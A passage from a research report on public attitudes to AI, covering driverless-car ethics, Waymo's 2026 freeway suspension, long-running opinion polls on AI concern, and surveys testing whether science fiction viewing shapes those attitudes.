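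*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), an advisory report by a European Commission expert group that Bonnefon chaired, made 20 recommendations but did not propose a ranking of victims based on his surveys. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash. It argued that this behaviour could still be acceptable if it followed from how the car distributed risk all the time, with the aim of improving safety and protecting different kinds of road user more equally. This is essentially the defenders' reply, applied to policy. The group also wanted manufacturers and regulators to reduce the extra danger that pedestrians and cyclists face, and it covered matters the trolley problem leaves out, such as privacy and responsibility for accidents.

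The trolley-problem frame clearly reached officials and left a trace in a national law, but it is much less clear that popular media were responsible. German legal scholars had discussed similar railway dilemmas since at least 1951, well before Foot. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes, partly because the state may not trade some innocent lives for others. A German commission would probably have reached much the same view on weighing lives without any radio programme or game about the trolley problem.

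### Waymo in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week in November 2026. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This fits the prediction, made by the engineers and Radiolab's host, that the main effect of driverless cars would be fewer injuries overall. Because Waymo sells rides rather than cars, its customers never face the choice that Bonnefon and his co-authors put to imaginary buyers.

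Its most serious regulatory trouble that month involved no dilemma either. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of its cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Similar incidents had occurred in May and continued despite an earlier restriction and the company's attempts to fix the problem. The department also cited an incident with highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to get past police who were holding back traffic.

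The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Lin's example of the overhanging branch fits these incidents better than his example of the school bus. A human driver usually understands what cones and a line of police cars mean, even in an unfamiliar arrangement. The cars failed at this everyday judgement, and a better rule for choosing victims would not have kept them out of the closure. A fault in shared software can also affect many cars at once, which helps explain why the department restricted a whole fleet after a handful of incidents.

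The defenders' point about risk still applies. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its miles were on ordinary streets, and the 82% figure is weak evidence about freeways. The figure is also an average over everyone on the road, so a fleet could injure far fewer people in total and still be more dangerous than human drivers to the crews who repair freeways at night. To find out, regulators would need to compare the fleet's crash and near-miss rates in work zones with those of human drivers on the same roads.

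## Opinion polls before and after ChatGPT

Pollsters asked about robots and AI for a decade before ChatGPT, so there is some record of what people feared when most of them knew AI only secondhand. The record is patchy because many surveys ran only once and few repeated the same question for long. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists the lack of good tracking studies among the main gaps in the research.

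### Eight stories put to British adults

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked people about the stories themselves. They surveyed 1,078 British adults from an online panel, weighted to match the population. They summed up each of Cave and Dihal's four hopes and four fears in a sentence, then asked whether people had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and whether they expected it to come true. People answered the last two questions on a scale from 1 to 10. Only the three lowest scores counted as "concerned" and only the three highest as "likely", so the figures leave out people with milder views.

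| Story | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 42% |

The first row doesn't measure the job-loss frame alone, because the sentence for obsolescence covered more than work. It suggested that people might come to depend too much on machines, which would replace humans at work, in relationships and in social life. Someone with a secure job who dreaded a lonelier world would have good reason to score it low. The researchers meant this item to be about work and the alienation item to be about personal relationships, and they acknowledge that they mixed the two by mistake. The 51% is therefore the share of people who disliked at least one part of the sentence.

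The survey's description of uprising was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It mentions no robot, weapon or revolt, so it measures worry about loss of control better than it measures belief in killer robots. Dominance, where AI provides the army with smarter weapons, was classed as a hope, but twice as many people were concerned about it (34%) as excited (17%).

The best-known stories did not cause the most concern, as they should have if hearing a story often made people afraid of it. Alienation worried as many people as obsolescence did, although far fewer had heard of it. Ease, the hope that computers will take over chores, was almost as well known as obsolescence (53%) but worried only 13%. This test is crude because it covers only eight stories and compares stories rather than people, but it suggests that people were judging the prospects themselves rather than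 reacting to how familiar they were.

Cave and colleagues also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, and 622 answered. A quarter of them (156) mentioned robots, and 42% gave a plausible account of computers doing something like thinking or learning. Almost 8% expressed anxiety, with or without a description, some in a single word such as "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction. The film they named most often was Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, with six mentions, while *The Terminator* had two.

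Those 14 people are about 2% of the total, and Brewer and colleagues' American respondents rarely named films either. This is weak evidence that films had little influence, because a person can get the idea of a robot from a film without naming it. The mentions of robots are not good evidence that films had much influence, since real robotics and AI overlap. The media explanation fits less well with the finding that people with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of the uprising story (39% against 47%). This surprised Cave and colleagues, who believed that the tabloids pushed the story hardest, with pictures of the Terminator.

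### Before ChatGPT, jobs usually came first

In a 2016 British Science Association survey, 60% of respondents expected robots and AI to lead to fewer jobs within ten years, and 36% believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival (Robohub, *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings*, 2016). Forty-five percent wanted robots to fly unmanned military aircraft, so armed machines did not seem to be the main worry.

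The longest European series comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, which interviewed people face to face about robots in 2012, 2014 and 2017. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel combined the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average view of robots fell slightly over the period, from 6.20 to 5.79, and most people remained favourable. Comfort with having a robot assist them at work fell further, from 5.09 to 4.17, and nearly all of that drop came after 2014. The Oxford estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk had been circulating for a year by then, but nothing in the survey links it to the drop.

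Before asking questions, interviewers read out a description of a robot as a helpful machine, such as a cleaner or a factory co-worker. This steered anyone thinking of Skynet towards a more useful machine, and probably made the answers more favourable.

Later surveys repeated some of the statements. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* gives the figures for 2012 and 2014. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024) gives the figures for 2024 and the change since 2017.

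| Share of Europeans who agreed that robots (from 2017, robots and AI) ... | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are good for society because they help people | 76% | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| need careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% | 84% |

Differences of a few points are unreliable because the questions began to include AI and the EU's membership changed. Even so, the table shows no sign that ChatGPT made Europeans much more fearful. Approval had been falling since 2012 and continued to fall, but more slowly. Fewer people thought that machines steal jobs in 2024 than in 2017.

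American polls from the time had similar results. Gnambs and Appel cite a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which Americans were about twice as likely to express worry as enthusiasm about robots in the workplace. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), Kelley, Yang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, cite Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's finding that 82% of Americans wanted AI and robots to be carefully managed. The team also ran its own survey of 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. On average, 53% of respondents expected AI to eliminate jobs and 22% expected it to create them, while 52% expected to lose privacy and 46% thought AI would weaken personal relationships.

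Job loss came top in most of these polls, but the wording favored it. "Fewer jobs" is a modest prediction that people can accept without much alarm, while a threat to human survival is about as extreme a claim as a pollster can offer. Few surveys asked about several dangers in equally strong words. The ranking also matches newspaper coverage, which regularly included automation, more closely than it matches film and television, where Noessel found no stories about mass unemployment.

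None of these polls seems to have included a question about whether people worried about a driverless car having to choose its victims. The closest is Eurobarometer's question about travelling in one. Europeans were uncomfortable with the idea, but their average comfort score rose slightly, from 2.71 out of 9 in 2014 to 2.87 in 2017, while magazines and researchers were making the dilemma famous.

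### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

The best American poll series is from the Pew Research Center, which has asked six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026).

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
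| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The December 2022 survey began 12 days after the release of ChatGPT, when most people had not tried it. Concern rose by 14 points over the next eight months and has barely moved since. Pew asked the same question in 2022 and 2023, so a change in wording cannot explain the rise. The 2021 question was different, with a short definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs".

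Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, points out that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. The ratio is correct but exaggerates the change, since it depends heavily on how small the excited group has become. Adding the first two columns of the table gives the share of Americans who were at least as concerned as excited, which was 84% in December 2022 and 88% the following summer. Most Americans, then, already had some concern about AI before they knew ChatGPT. In 2023, mainly, many people with mixed feelings became more concerned than excited.

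Answers to other questions changed at other times. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to the Pew Research Center, although general concern was flat. In surveys for Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled, most of all among young adults. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that the share in these surveys who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly four in ten in a year. US opinion has therefore shifted at least twice, with one shift in 2023 and a smaller one in 2026, and the two shifts appeared in answers to different questions.

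### What people said in 2026

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all based on random samples, and in every one negative views outnumbered positive ones. The size of each group depended a good deal on the question's wording, and many people chose a middle option when there was one. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which included a middle option, most Americans called AI's effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 55% chose harm and 34% good.

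Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. That seems fair if the risk can be small, but the poll did not ask how likely people thought it was, and someone who puts the chance at 1% can still be somewhat concerned. The British Science Association's earlier figure of 36% came from a different country and a different question, so the two polls do not show that fear of extinction has doubled.

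Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%. If the public's fears came mainly from *The Terminator*, more people would presumably have chosen AI agents than humans. However, a third is still a large share, and respondents had to choose between two dangers they might fear equally.

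In late September, the AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Before 2022, pollsters seldom asked about loss of control, and their questions were vague, but it now ranks level with jobs. However, respondents were rating priorities for the government, and people may want a safeguard against a disaster without expecting the disaster to happen.

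*AI and the Future of Work* (2026), from the Policy Institute at King's College London, reports an April survey of 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over. Sixty-nine per cent were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, and 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates, "leading to widespread unemployment". Only 17% expected AI to create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. Twenty-two per cent thought jobs would disappear fast enough to cause civil unrest.

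This was the first survey in a new series, so it has no earlier results to compare with. The nearest earlier figure is from 2016, when 60% expected fewer jobs. The 2026 statement is much stronger, because it adds "far more" and widespread unemployment, so a similar score probably means that people have become more pessimistic, though we can't tell by how much. The two polls do show that, six years before ChatGPT existed, most of the British public already expected AI to destroy jobs.

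### Can old films explain a new rise?

By 2022, American audiences had been watching dangerous machines on screen for decades. In a 2016 CBS News poll that Kelley and colleagues cite, only 19% said they had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. This exposure hardly changed from year to year, so it cannot by itself explain a jump of 14 points in eight months. *M3GAN*, about a murderous robot doll, and other new films came out in that time, but similar films had come out in most earlier years without any such jump.

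Films may still have helped set the level from which concern rose. More than eight in ten Americans were at least as concerned as excited in 2021, when very few had knowingly used AI, so most of them must have got that concern from something other than using it. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 40% said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, about as many as named television news (42%) or social media (45%), while only 13% named their own use of AI products. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, but these answers at least show that fiction was a common source.

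The films may also have affected how people reacted to ChatGPT. People who had spent years watching clever machines turn on their owners might have found a fluent chatbot more sinister than others did. If so, this effect stayed mostly hidden until the technology arrived.

National totals cannot show whether watching science fiction beforehand made people react more strongly to ChatGPT. Suppose that in 2022, 36% of people who seldom watched science fiction were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 40% of an equally large group who often watched it. If the shares a year later were 50% and 54%, both groups rose by 14 points, and their viewing explains none of the rise. If they were 45% and 59%, concern rose about twice as much among frequent viewers, as we would expect if science fiction had strengthened their reaction. The national figure goes from 38% to 52% in both cases. To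 tell them apart, researchers would have needed to record people's viewing before ChatGPT and question the same people again afterwards. Even then, frequent viewers might have reacted more strongly because they also follow technology news more closely.

Cultivation theory predicts a slow drift in opinion rather than a jump, and the European figures from 2012 to 2017 look more like a drift. But a slow drift has many possible causes. Gnambs and Appel suggest that, even without any media influence, people are drawn to a technology's benefits while it is remote and give more weight to its drawbacks as it comes closer. On this account, Europeans became less favourable towards robots at work because they began to expect them there, and Americans became less favourable towards AI in 2023 because it had arrived.

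Differences between countries are also hard to explain by films alone. When Kelley and colleagues asked what feelings AI brought to mind, about three in ten Americans, Canadians, Australians and French people gave a worried answer, compared with 14% of South Koreans and 9% of Indians. Hollywood's robots are well known in South Korea too, and South Koreans were the most likely to talk about robots, science fiction or the future, yet they were among the least likely to sound worried. The Indian figure is less reliable, since online panels there consist largely of city dwellers, and respondents tend to give answers they think the pollster wants.

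### The other candidates

Personal use of AI, the most obvious alternative explanation, doesn't fit the timing well. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 51% of Americans still never used AI for personal activities in April 2025, so regular users must have been a minority when concern jumped two years earlier. The share who never used it fell to 38% by November 2025. If using AI made people more or less anxious, concern should have shifted over those months, but Pew's figure was 50% in June 2025 and 52% a year later.

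Opposite effects on different people could still cancel out. In the survey by the Policy Institute at King's College London, university students were much more likely than the general public to call AI positive for the country (47% against 28%). They were also more likely to think it would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (34% against 22%). Familiarity with AI seems to have made students both more hopeful about it and more worried about its consequences.

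News and expert warnings explain the 2023 jump much better. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both made headlines around the world, and both came between the two Pew surveys. So did the launch of several rival chatbots and much reporting about which jobs they would replace. Because there was no Pew survey between December and the end of July, we can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the chatbots or the reporting on them.

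Real incidents can explain little of public opinion before 2026, and the evidence for 2026 is uneven. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, between several pairs of polls. In Quinnipiac's surveys, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the share holding that view as 63% in February, almost the same as the 64% AP-NORC found after the break-in, although Pew offered a "not sure" option and AP-NORC apparently did not. The cooling that Gallup measured came in May, before the break-in. However, a September poll was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026). The incident may have made people who were already worried more worried, or turned their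 attention to loss of control, without changing their answers to broad questions about harm or speed.

By the autumn of 2026 the warnings also came from people who build the technology. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, describe the danger that AI could escape human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and add that even leaders of companies developing the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. An old film may help people who hear this on the news picture the danger, but the executives' warnings give them the reason to take it seriously.

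Politics now also shapes opinion about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears falling behind China, and Republicans may be following his lead. Democrats and Republicans grew up with much the same films, so the 22-point gap is more likely to come from the politics of 2026 than from films.

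## Surveys that compare what people watch with what they believe

National polls show how opinion changes, but pollsters seldom ask what people watch. In a few American surveys, researchers asked the same people what they watch and what they think about AI. If science fiction taught people to fear AI, frequent viewers should be more afraid of it than similar people who seldom watch. The surveys found small differences, and in some comparisons the frequent viewers were less afraid.

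### More fearful, or more in favour?

In the Chapman Survey of American Fears in May 2015, a representative sample of 1,541 adults rated their fear of four things from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid): robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing people at work, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. The average was 1.93, just short of "slightly afraid", and about 26% of people fell into the more fearful groups.

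People who watched more science fiction were only slightly more afraid. The correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After adjustment for sex, age, education, income and employment, viewing accounted for 0.4% of the variation in fear. In a sample of about 1,500 people, an effect this small can be statistically significant, but it is too small to help predict whether a particular viewer is afraid.

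The question about viewing covered fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies as well as science fiction, so a fan of vampire series counted as heavily exposed. Fear of robots and AI also had a much stronger correlation with fear of loneliness (0.25) and of drones (0.36) than with viewing. Some people are more anxious than others, or readier to admit it, and anxious people may be drawn to frightening stories. The survey also cannot separate the job-loss frame from loss of control, because people who feared one of the four things usually feared the others, and the analysis combined all four into a single score.

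A survey in March 2020 seemed to show the opposite. University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors* (2020) reports that 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction favoured developing AI, against 55% of those who did not watch it. Paul Brewer, a communication researcher who helped run the survey, found this striking because films so often portray AI negatively. The two surveys do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can be nervous about a technology and still want it developed. But if frequent viewers were keener on AI than non-viewers, it is hard to see how the genre could have turned them against it.

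Self-selection could explain the whole gap. Suppose 400 people in a group of 1,000 are keen on technology. Of these, 70% watch science fiction and 75% support AI. Of the other 600, 30% watch it and 45% support AI. Within each group, viewers and non-viewers are equally supportive, so watching has no effect. Yet 63% of viewers support AI, compared with 52% of non-viewers, because most viewers are keen on technology. This gap is almost exactly the same size as the one in the real survey.

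Researchers try to remove such differences by comparing people who are alike in other respects. When Brewer and colleagues adjusted the same data for education, income, sex, trust in scientific authority, reliance on technology and several other things, the gap between viewers and non-viewers was no longer statistically significant. This fits the self-selection explanation but does not prove it. They also adjusted for how often people followed technology news and talked about technology. If watching science fiction leads people to do more of either, the adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for.

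### Where people said they learned about AI

For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 American adults in spring 2020, chosen to match the population in age, education and gender. They asked where respondents got their information rather than measuring how much they watched. Respondents could tick several sources, and 572 ticked the news, 560 entertainment and 475 social sources.

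Respondents also ticked the things they thought AI could do. About half (624) thought it could replace human jobs, and 228 (19%) thought it could take over the world. Many more (527) recognised killer robots as an image associated with AI when choosing from a list, although helpful robots were picked more often (647).

People who listed entertainment as a source of information were not significantly more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. This is some evidence against the claim that films created that belief, because a takeover is the danger they are best known for. However, most Americans had seen at least one well-known AI film, so a survey of this kind mostly compares viewers who list entertainment as a source with viewers who don't.

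People who ticked entertainment did have 39% higher odds of holding each of two other beliefs, that AI could replace jobs and that it could carry out surveillance. For people who ticked the news, the odds were 45% and 57% higher. The result for jobs is odd, since Noessel found no screen stories about mass unemployment. One possible explanation is that people who tick many boxes in one question tend to tick many in the next, which would link almost any source with almost any ability. Nader and colleagues concluded that relying on news rather than entertainment made little difference to people's beliefs.

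The question about takeover was also a poor measure of fear because it asked what AI can do now. Someone who expected disaster in thirty years could reasonably leave the box empty in 2020. In focus groups that Nader and colleagues held beforehand with students and staff at the University of Texas, only one person called a doomsday like the one in *The Terminator* realistic. But that person described an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another, and would "accidentally turn the world into ash" while trying to improve some product. The survey had no box for losing control of an AI that hadn't rebelled.

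### What "four times more likely" means

Nader and colleagues found stronger associations when they compared people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically with people who didn't. The first group was "nearly 4 times more likely" to imagine an affectionate relationship with an AI. That figure is an odds ratio, and the paper's counts show that it exaggerates the difference if read as a comparison of percentages.

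Among people who gave a definite answer about relationships, 153 of the 361 who found screen AI realistic thought one possible and 208 did not, which gives odds of 0.74. Among those who found screen AI unrealistic, 23 thought one possible and 126 did not, which gives odds of 0.18. The first group's odds were 4.0 times the second's, but its members were about 2.7 times as likely to think a relationship possible (42% compared with 15%), which is still a large difference.

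| Belief | Found screen AI realistic | Found it unrealistic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have a relationship with an AI | 42% (153 of 361) | 15% (23 of 149) | 4.0 |
| AI can take over the world | 24% (108 of 455) | 19% (33 of 175) | 1.3 |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% (247 of 455) | 69% (120 of 175) | 0.5 |
| AI can carry out surveillance | 45% (207 of 455) | 59% (104 of 175) | 0.6 |
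| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% (300 of 362) | 64% (77 of 121) | 2.8 |

The takeover result is the most relevant to whether films are linked to fear of AI, but it appears to contain a mistake. Nader and colleagues report the result as significant, with a p-value of .005. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups held the same view, so .005 would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the counts printed beside the p-value give a much higher one.

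Of the 630 people in this comparison, 141 believed in a takeover. If that belief were unrelated to realism, we would expect about 102 believers among the 455 people who found screen AI realistic and 39 among the other 175. The actual numbers were 108 and 33, a difference of about six people in each group. The standard chi-square test squares each gap between an actual and an expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. The total here is 1.73, which gives a p-value of about 0.19, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in roughly one survey in five. The other four rows are comfortably significant by the same test.

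Unless its counts are misprinted, the survey in *Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence through Entertainment Media* (Baker, Scott and Toprac, 2021) gives no good evidence that people who find screen AI realistic are more likely to believe in a takeover. This undermines part of the paper's main conclusion, that such people more readily see AI as an "apocalyptic robot". The survey data are public, so readers can settle the question.

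In the reliable results, people who found AI on screen realistic were more optimistic about its future and less likely to think it could take jobs or spy on them. Nader and colleagues suggest that films and news encourage different beliefs because films focus on destruction and romance, while the news covers jobs and privacy. Researchers' counts of topics in films and newspapers are consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't explain why people who find AI in films realistic would be more optimistic.

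Reverse causation is a serious problem here, because people judge a film's realism by comparing it with what they already believe. A man who thinks he could fall in love with a machine will naturally find *Her* realistic. He may have believed this before he saw the film, or may never have seen it. Age and sex could also explain some of the results. Younger people and men were more open to a relationship with an AI, while older people and women were more likely to think AI could replace jobs. If younger men were also more willing to call screen AI realistic, that alone could produce much of the pattern, and these simple comparisons don't control for either age or sex.

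### Following the same people for six months

Brewer and colleagues addressed some of these difficulties with a panel survey, measuring viewing first and looking for changes in attitude later. They interviewed most of the March 2020 respondents again between 21 September and 2 October.

When asked in March what AI first brought to mind, about 13% of people gave an answer that fitted the Pandora's box frame, 11% named something from science fiction and 9% gave a social progress answer. The Pandora's box answers included takeover and job loss, while 39 people mentioned surveillance and 37 said AI was scary. Only about 1% of people gave both a Pandora's box answer and a science fiction one, but the two probably overlapped more than that in people's minds. Many answers were a single word, and someone who wrote "Skynet" probably had a danger in mind too.

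Frequent viewers of science fiction were no more likely than others to give a Pandora's box answer, but they were more likely to name a fictional AI. The odds of naming one rose by a factor of about 1.3 with each step up the viewing scale. The scale has three steps, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, so the odds were about 2.3 times as high at the top as at the bottom. The paper prints an odds ratio of 10.02, which must be a misprint, because the coefficient beside it is 0.28, and raising the mathematical constant *e* to that power gives about 1.3.

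Films gave people examples that came readily to mind, but naming one was also a poor guide to a person's opinion of AI. The researchers measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, based on questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. People who gave a Pandora's box answer scored 0.26 lower than otherwise similar people, while those who named science fiction scored only 0.03 lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

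Average support in the panel rose slightly over the six months, from 2.57 to 2.66. Brewer and colleagues found that, among people who had started with the same level of support, viewing science fiction made no detectable difference by itself. Each step up the viewing scale went with a rise of 0.02 points in support, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Nearly daily viewers might therefore have ended up anywhere from about an eighth of a point less supportive to about a quarter of a point more supportive than people who seldom watched.

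Following technology news did predict a change in support for AI. Each step up that scale went with 0.10 points more support, or 0.30 from bottom to top. Brewer and colleagues attribute this to the mostly favourable tone of the coverage. That is reasonable, but a panel cannot fully rule out self-selection. Someone whose interest in AI was already growing in March might have read more about it and come to support it more without being persuaded by the articles.

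The result for science fiction is better evidence against a quick effect than against cultivation, because most respondents had been watching films for decades before the first interview. If *The Terminator* had alarmed someone in 1991, that would already have lowered their score in March 2020, and the analysis deliberately set aside differences in that first score. It could detect only the effect of another six months of viewing, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people had other worries. About 38% of the original respondents missed the second interview.

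### When viewing did seem to matter

An average of zero can conceal opposite effects in different people. Brewer and colleagues therefore tested whether the relationship between viewing and change in support depended on how often people followed technology news and how often they talked about technology. They found that it depended on both. The change in support that went with each step up the viewing scale was

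0.02 + (0.06 × news) − (0.09 × talk)

where news and talk each run from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). For someone at 0 on both, the result is 0.02, or practically nothing. News pushes it up and talk pushes it down. Since there are three steps between people who seldom watch and people who watch nearly every day, multiplying by three gives the difference in support between them:

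| | Seldom talks about technology | Talks about it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follows technology news | +0.06 | −0.75 |
| Follows it nearly every day | +0.60 | −0.21 |

Frequent viewers became more supportive of AI than non-viewers did if they kept up with the news but seldom talked about technology, and less supportive if they talked about technology constantly but ignored the news. At the panel's average levels of news (1.60) and talk (1.15), the formula gives 0.01 per step. The two tendencies almost exactly cancel, which is why viewing seemed to have no effect on average.

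Brewer and colleagues illustrate the news result with a gap of 0.59 points between frequent viewers and non-viewers among people who regularly followed technology news. That figure matches the formula only for people who seldom talked about technology. For regular news readers who talked about it an average amount, the gap would be about 0.29. They also report a gap of nearly a full point between science fiction fans who talked about technology and those who did not, but this seems to apply to people who hardly followed the news.

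The researchers had predicted the combined effect of viewing and news, partly because James Bingaman and colleagues had found in an experiment that images of AI and the text beside them could reinforce each other. Favourable articles might help a viewer take *Star Trek*'s android seriously and dismiss Skynet as far-fetched. They had made no prediction about talk, but afterwards suggested that menacing machines are more interesting to discuss than helpful ones, so friends who talk about films encourage each other's doubts. That seems plausible, but the survey measured only how often people talked about new technology, which could include conversations about phones.

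Including these combinations does little to improve the prediction of people's attitudes. The analysis without them accounted for 48.5% of the variation in autumn support, and adding all three (including one between news and talk) raised this to 49.3%. Some of the extreme groups in the table are also probably small, since people who talk about technology every day usually read about it. Brewer and colleagues warn against making too much of the result. It does show that whether science fiction makes people more hostile to AI may depend on what else they read and discuss.

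### Viewers with stronger opinions

A later survey suggests that science fiction viewers may have more opinions about AI, both for and against. Between 8 and 18 December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues questioned 1,035 American adults about programs that generate images (*Artists or art thieves?*, 2024). Frequent viewers of science fiction supported AI art more than those who seldom watched it, by 0.39 points on a scale from 0 to 4. They also agreed more, by 0.21 points, that such programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

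No well-known film had dealt with AI image generators, so viewers could not have picked up these opinions directly from a plot. They may have generalised from stories about other machines, some helpful and some threatening. Brewer and Cuddy's team prefers this explanation. But frequent viewers also gave stronger answers on both subjects, with fewer in the middle of the scale, and so did people who closely followed technology news. An interest in technology could lead people to watch science fiction, follow the news and form firm views about AI, without any of these causing the others.

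In the same survey, viewing may have affected how people responded to a warning. Before answering, some respondents saw a tweet from an artist who was "extremely concerned" about image generators. The tweet reduced support for AI art, and more so among people who watched a lot of science fiction. This is consistent with fiction having prepared its audience to take such warnings seriously, and with films having made people react more strongly to ChatGPT than they otherwise would have. However, the researchers looked for several such combinations and found only this one with viewing, so the result needs repeating. They also randomized only the tweets, not viewing habits, so frequent viewers may have reacted more strongly for some other reason, such as knowing more artists online.

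### One question for a lifetime of films

Nearly all these surveys measured viewing with a single question about how often people watch. Someone who watches only *Star Trek* gets the same score as someone who watches as often but prefers *Black Mirror*. If the first becomes 0.3 points more favourable to AI and the second 0.3 points less, the changes cancel out and the survey shows no effect. Other surveys are even less specific. Kelley and colleagues cite one in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, an answer that covers both *Ex Machina* and a relative's social media posts.

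A researcher who knew exactly what a person had watched could still misjudge what that person took from it, because viewers disagree about how the same titles portray AI. In Nader and colleagues' survey, 26% thought *Black Mirror* portrayed AI positively, 26% thought it did so negatively, and 40% saw a mixture. Even the *Terminator* films struck 16% as positive and 40% as mixed. Those answers are understandable, since in most of the sequels a reprogrammed Terminator protects the heroes.

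Surveys can also measure how absorbed people become in what they watch. For *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 American adults in February 2024 about two technologies that do not exist: copying a human mind into a computer and transforming another planet so that people can live there. People know about these almost entirely from stories and speculation, as was largely true of AI before ChatGPT. Respondents who watched science fiction at least a few times a month also said how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt in it.

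Frequent viewers were more supportive of both mind uploading and transforming planets. The gap was large for mind uploading, with people who watched nearly every day scoring about 0.9 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than people who seldom watched, after allowing for science news, age, education and other differences. *Black Mirror* has shown uploaded minds being enslaved and tortured, but such stories had evidently not turned the genre's regular audience against the idea. Immersion predicted support for transforming planets and a belief that people would develop both technologies, but not support for mind uploading.

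Brewer and Cuddy point out that few people are likely to have views on mind uploading strong enough to determine what they watch. That makes simple reverse causation less plausible than it is for AI in general. Self-selection is still possible, because a taste for bold ideas about the future would lead a person both to science fiction and to enthusiasm for new planets. The measure of immersion is also flawed, because people who seldom watched science fiction automatically scored 0, the same as regular viewers who felt no immersion. The score therefore partly reflects whether people watch the genre, so the survey cannot cleanly separate being absorbed in a story from having chosen to watch it.

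## Experiments on films, images and the words "killer robots"

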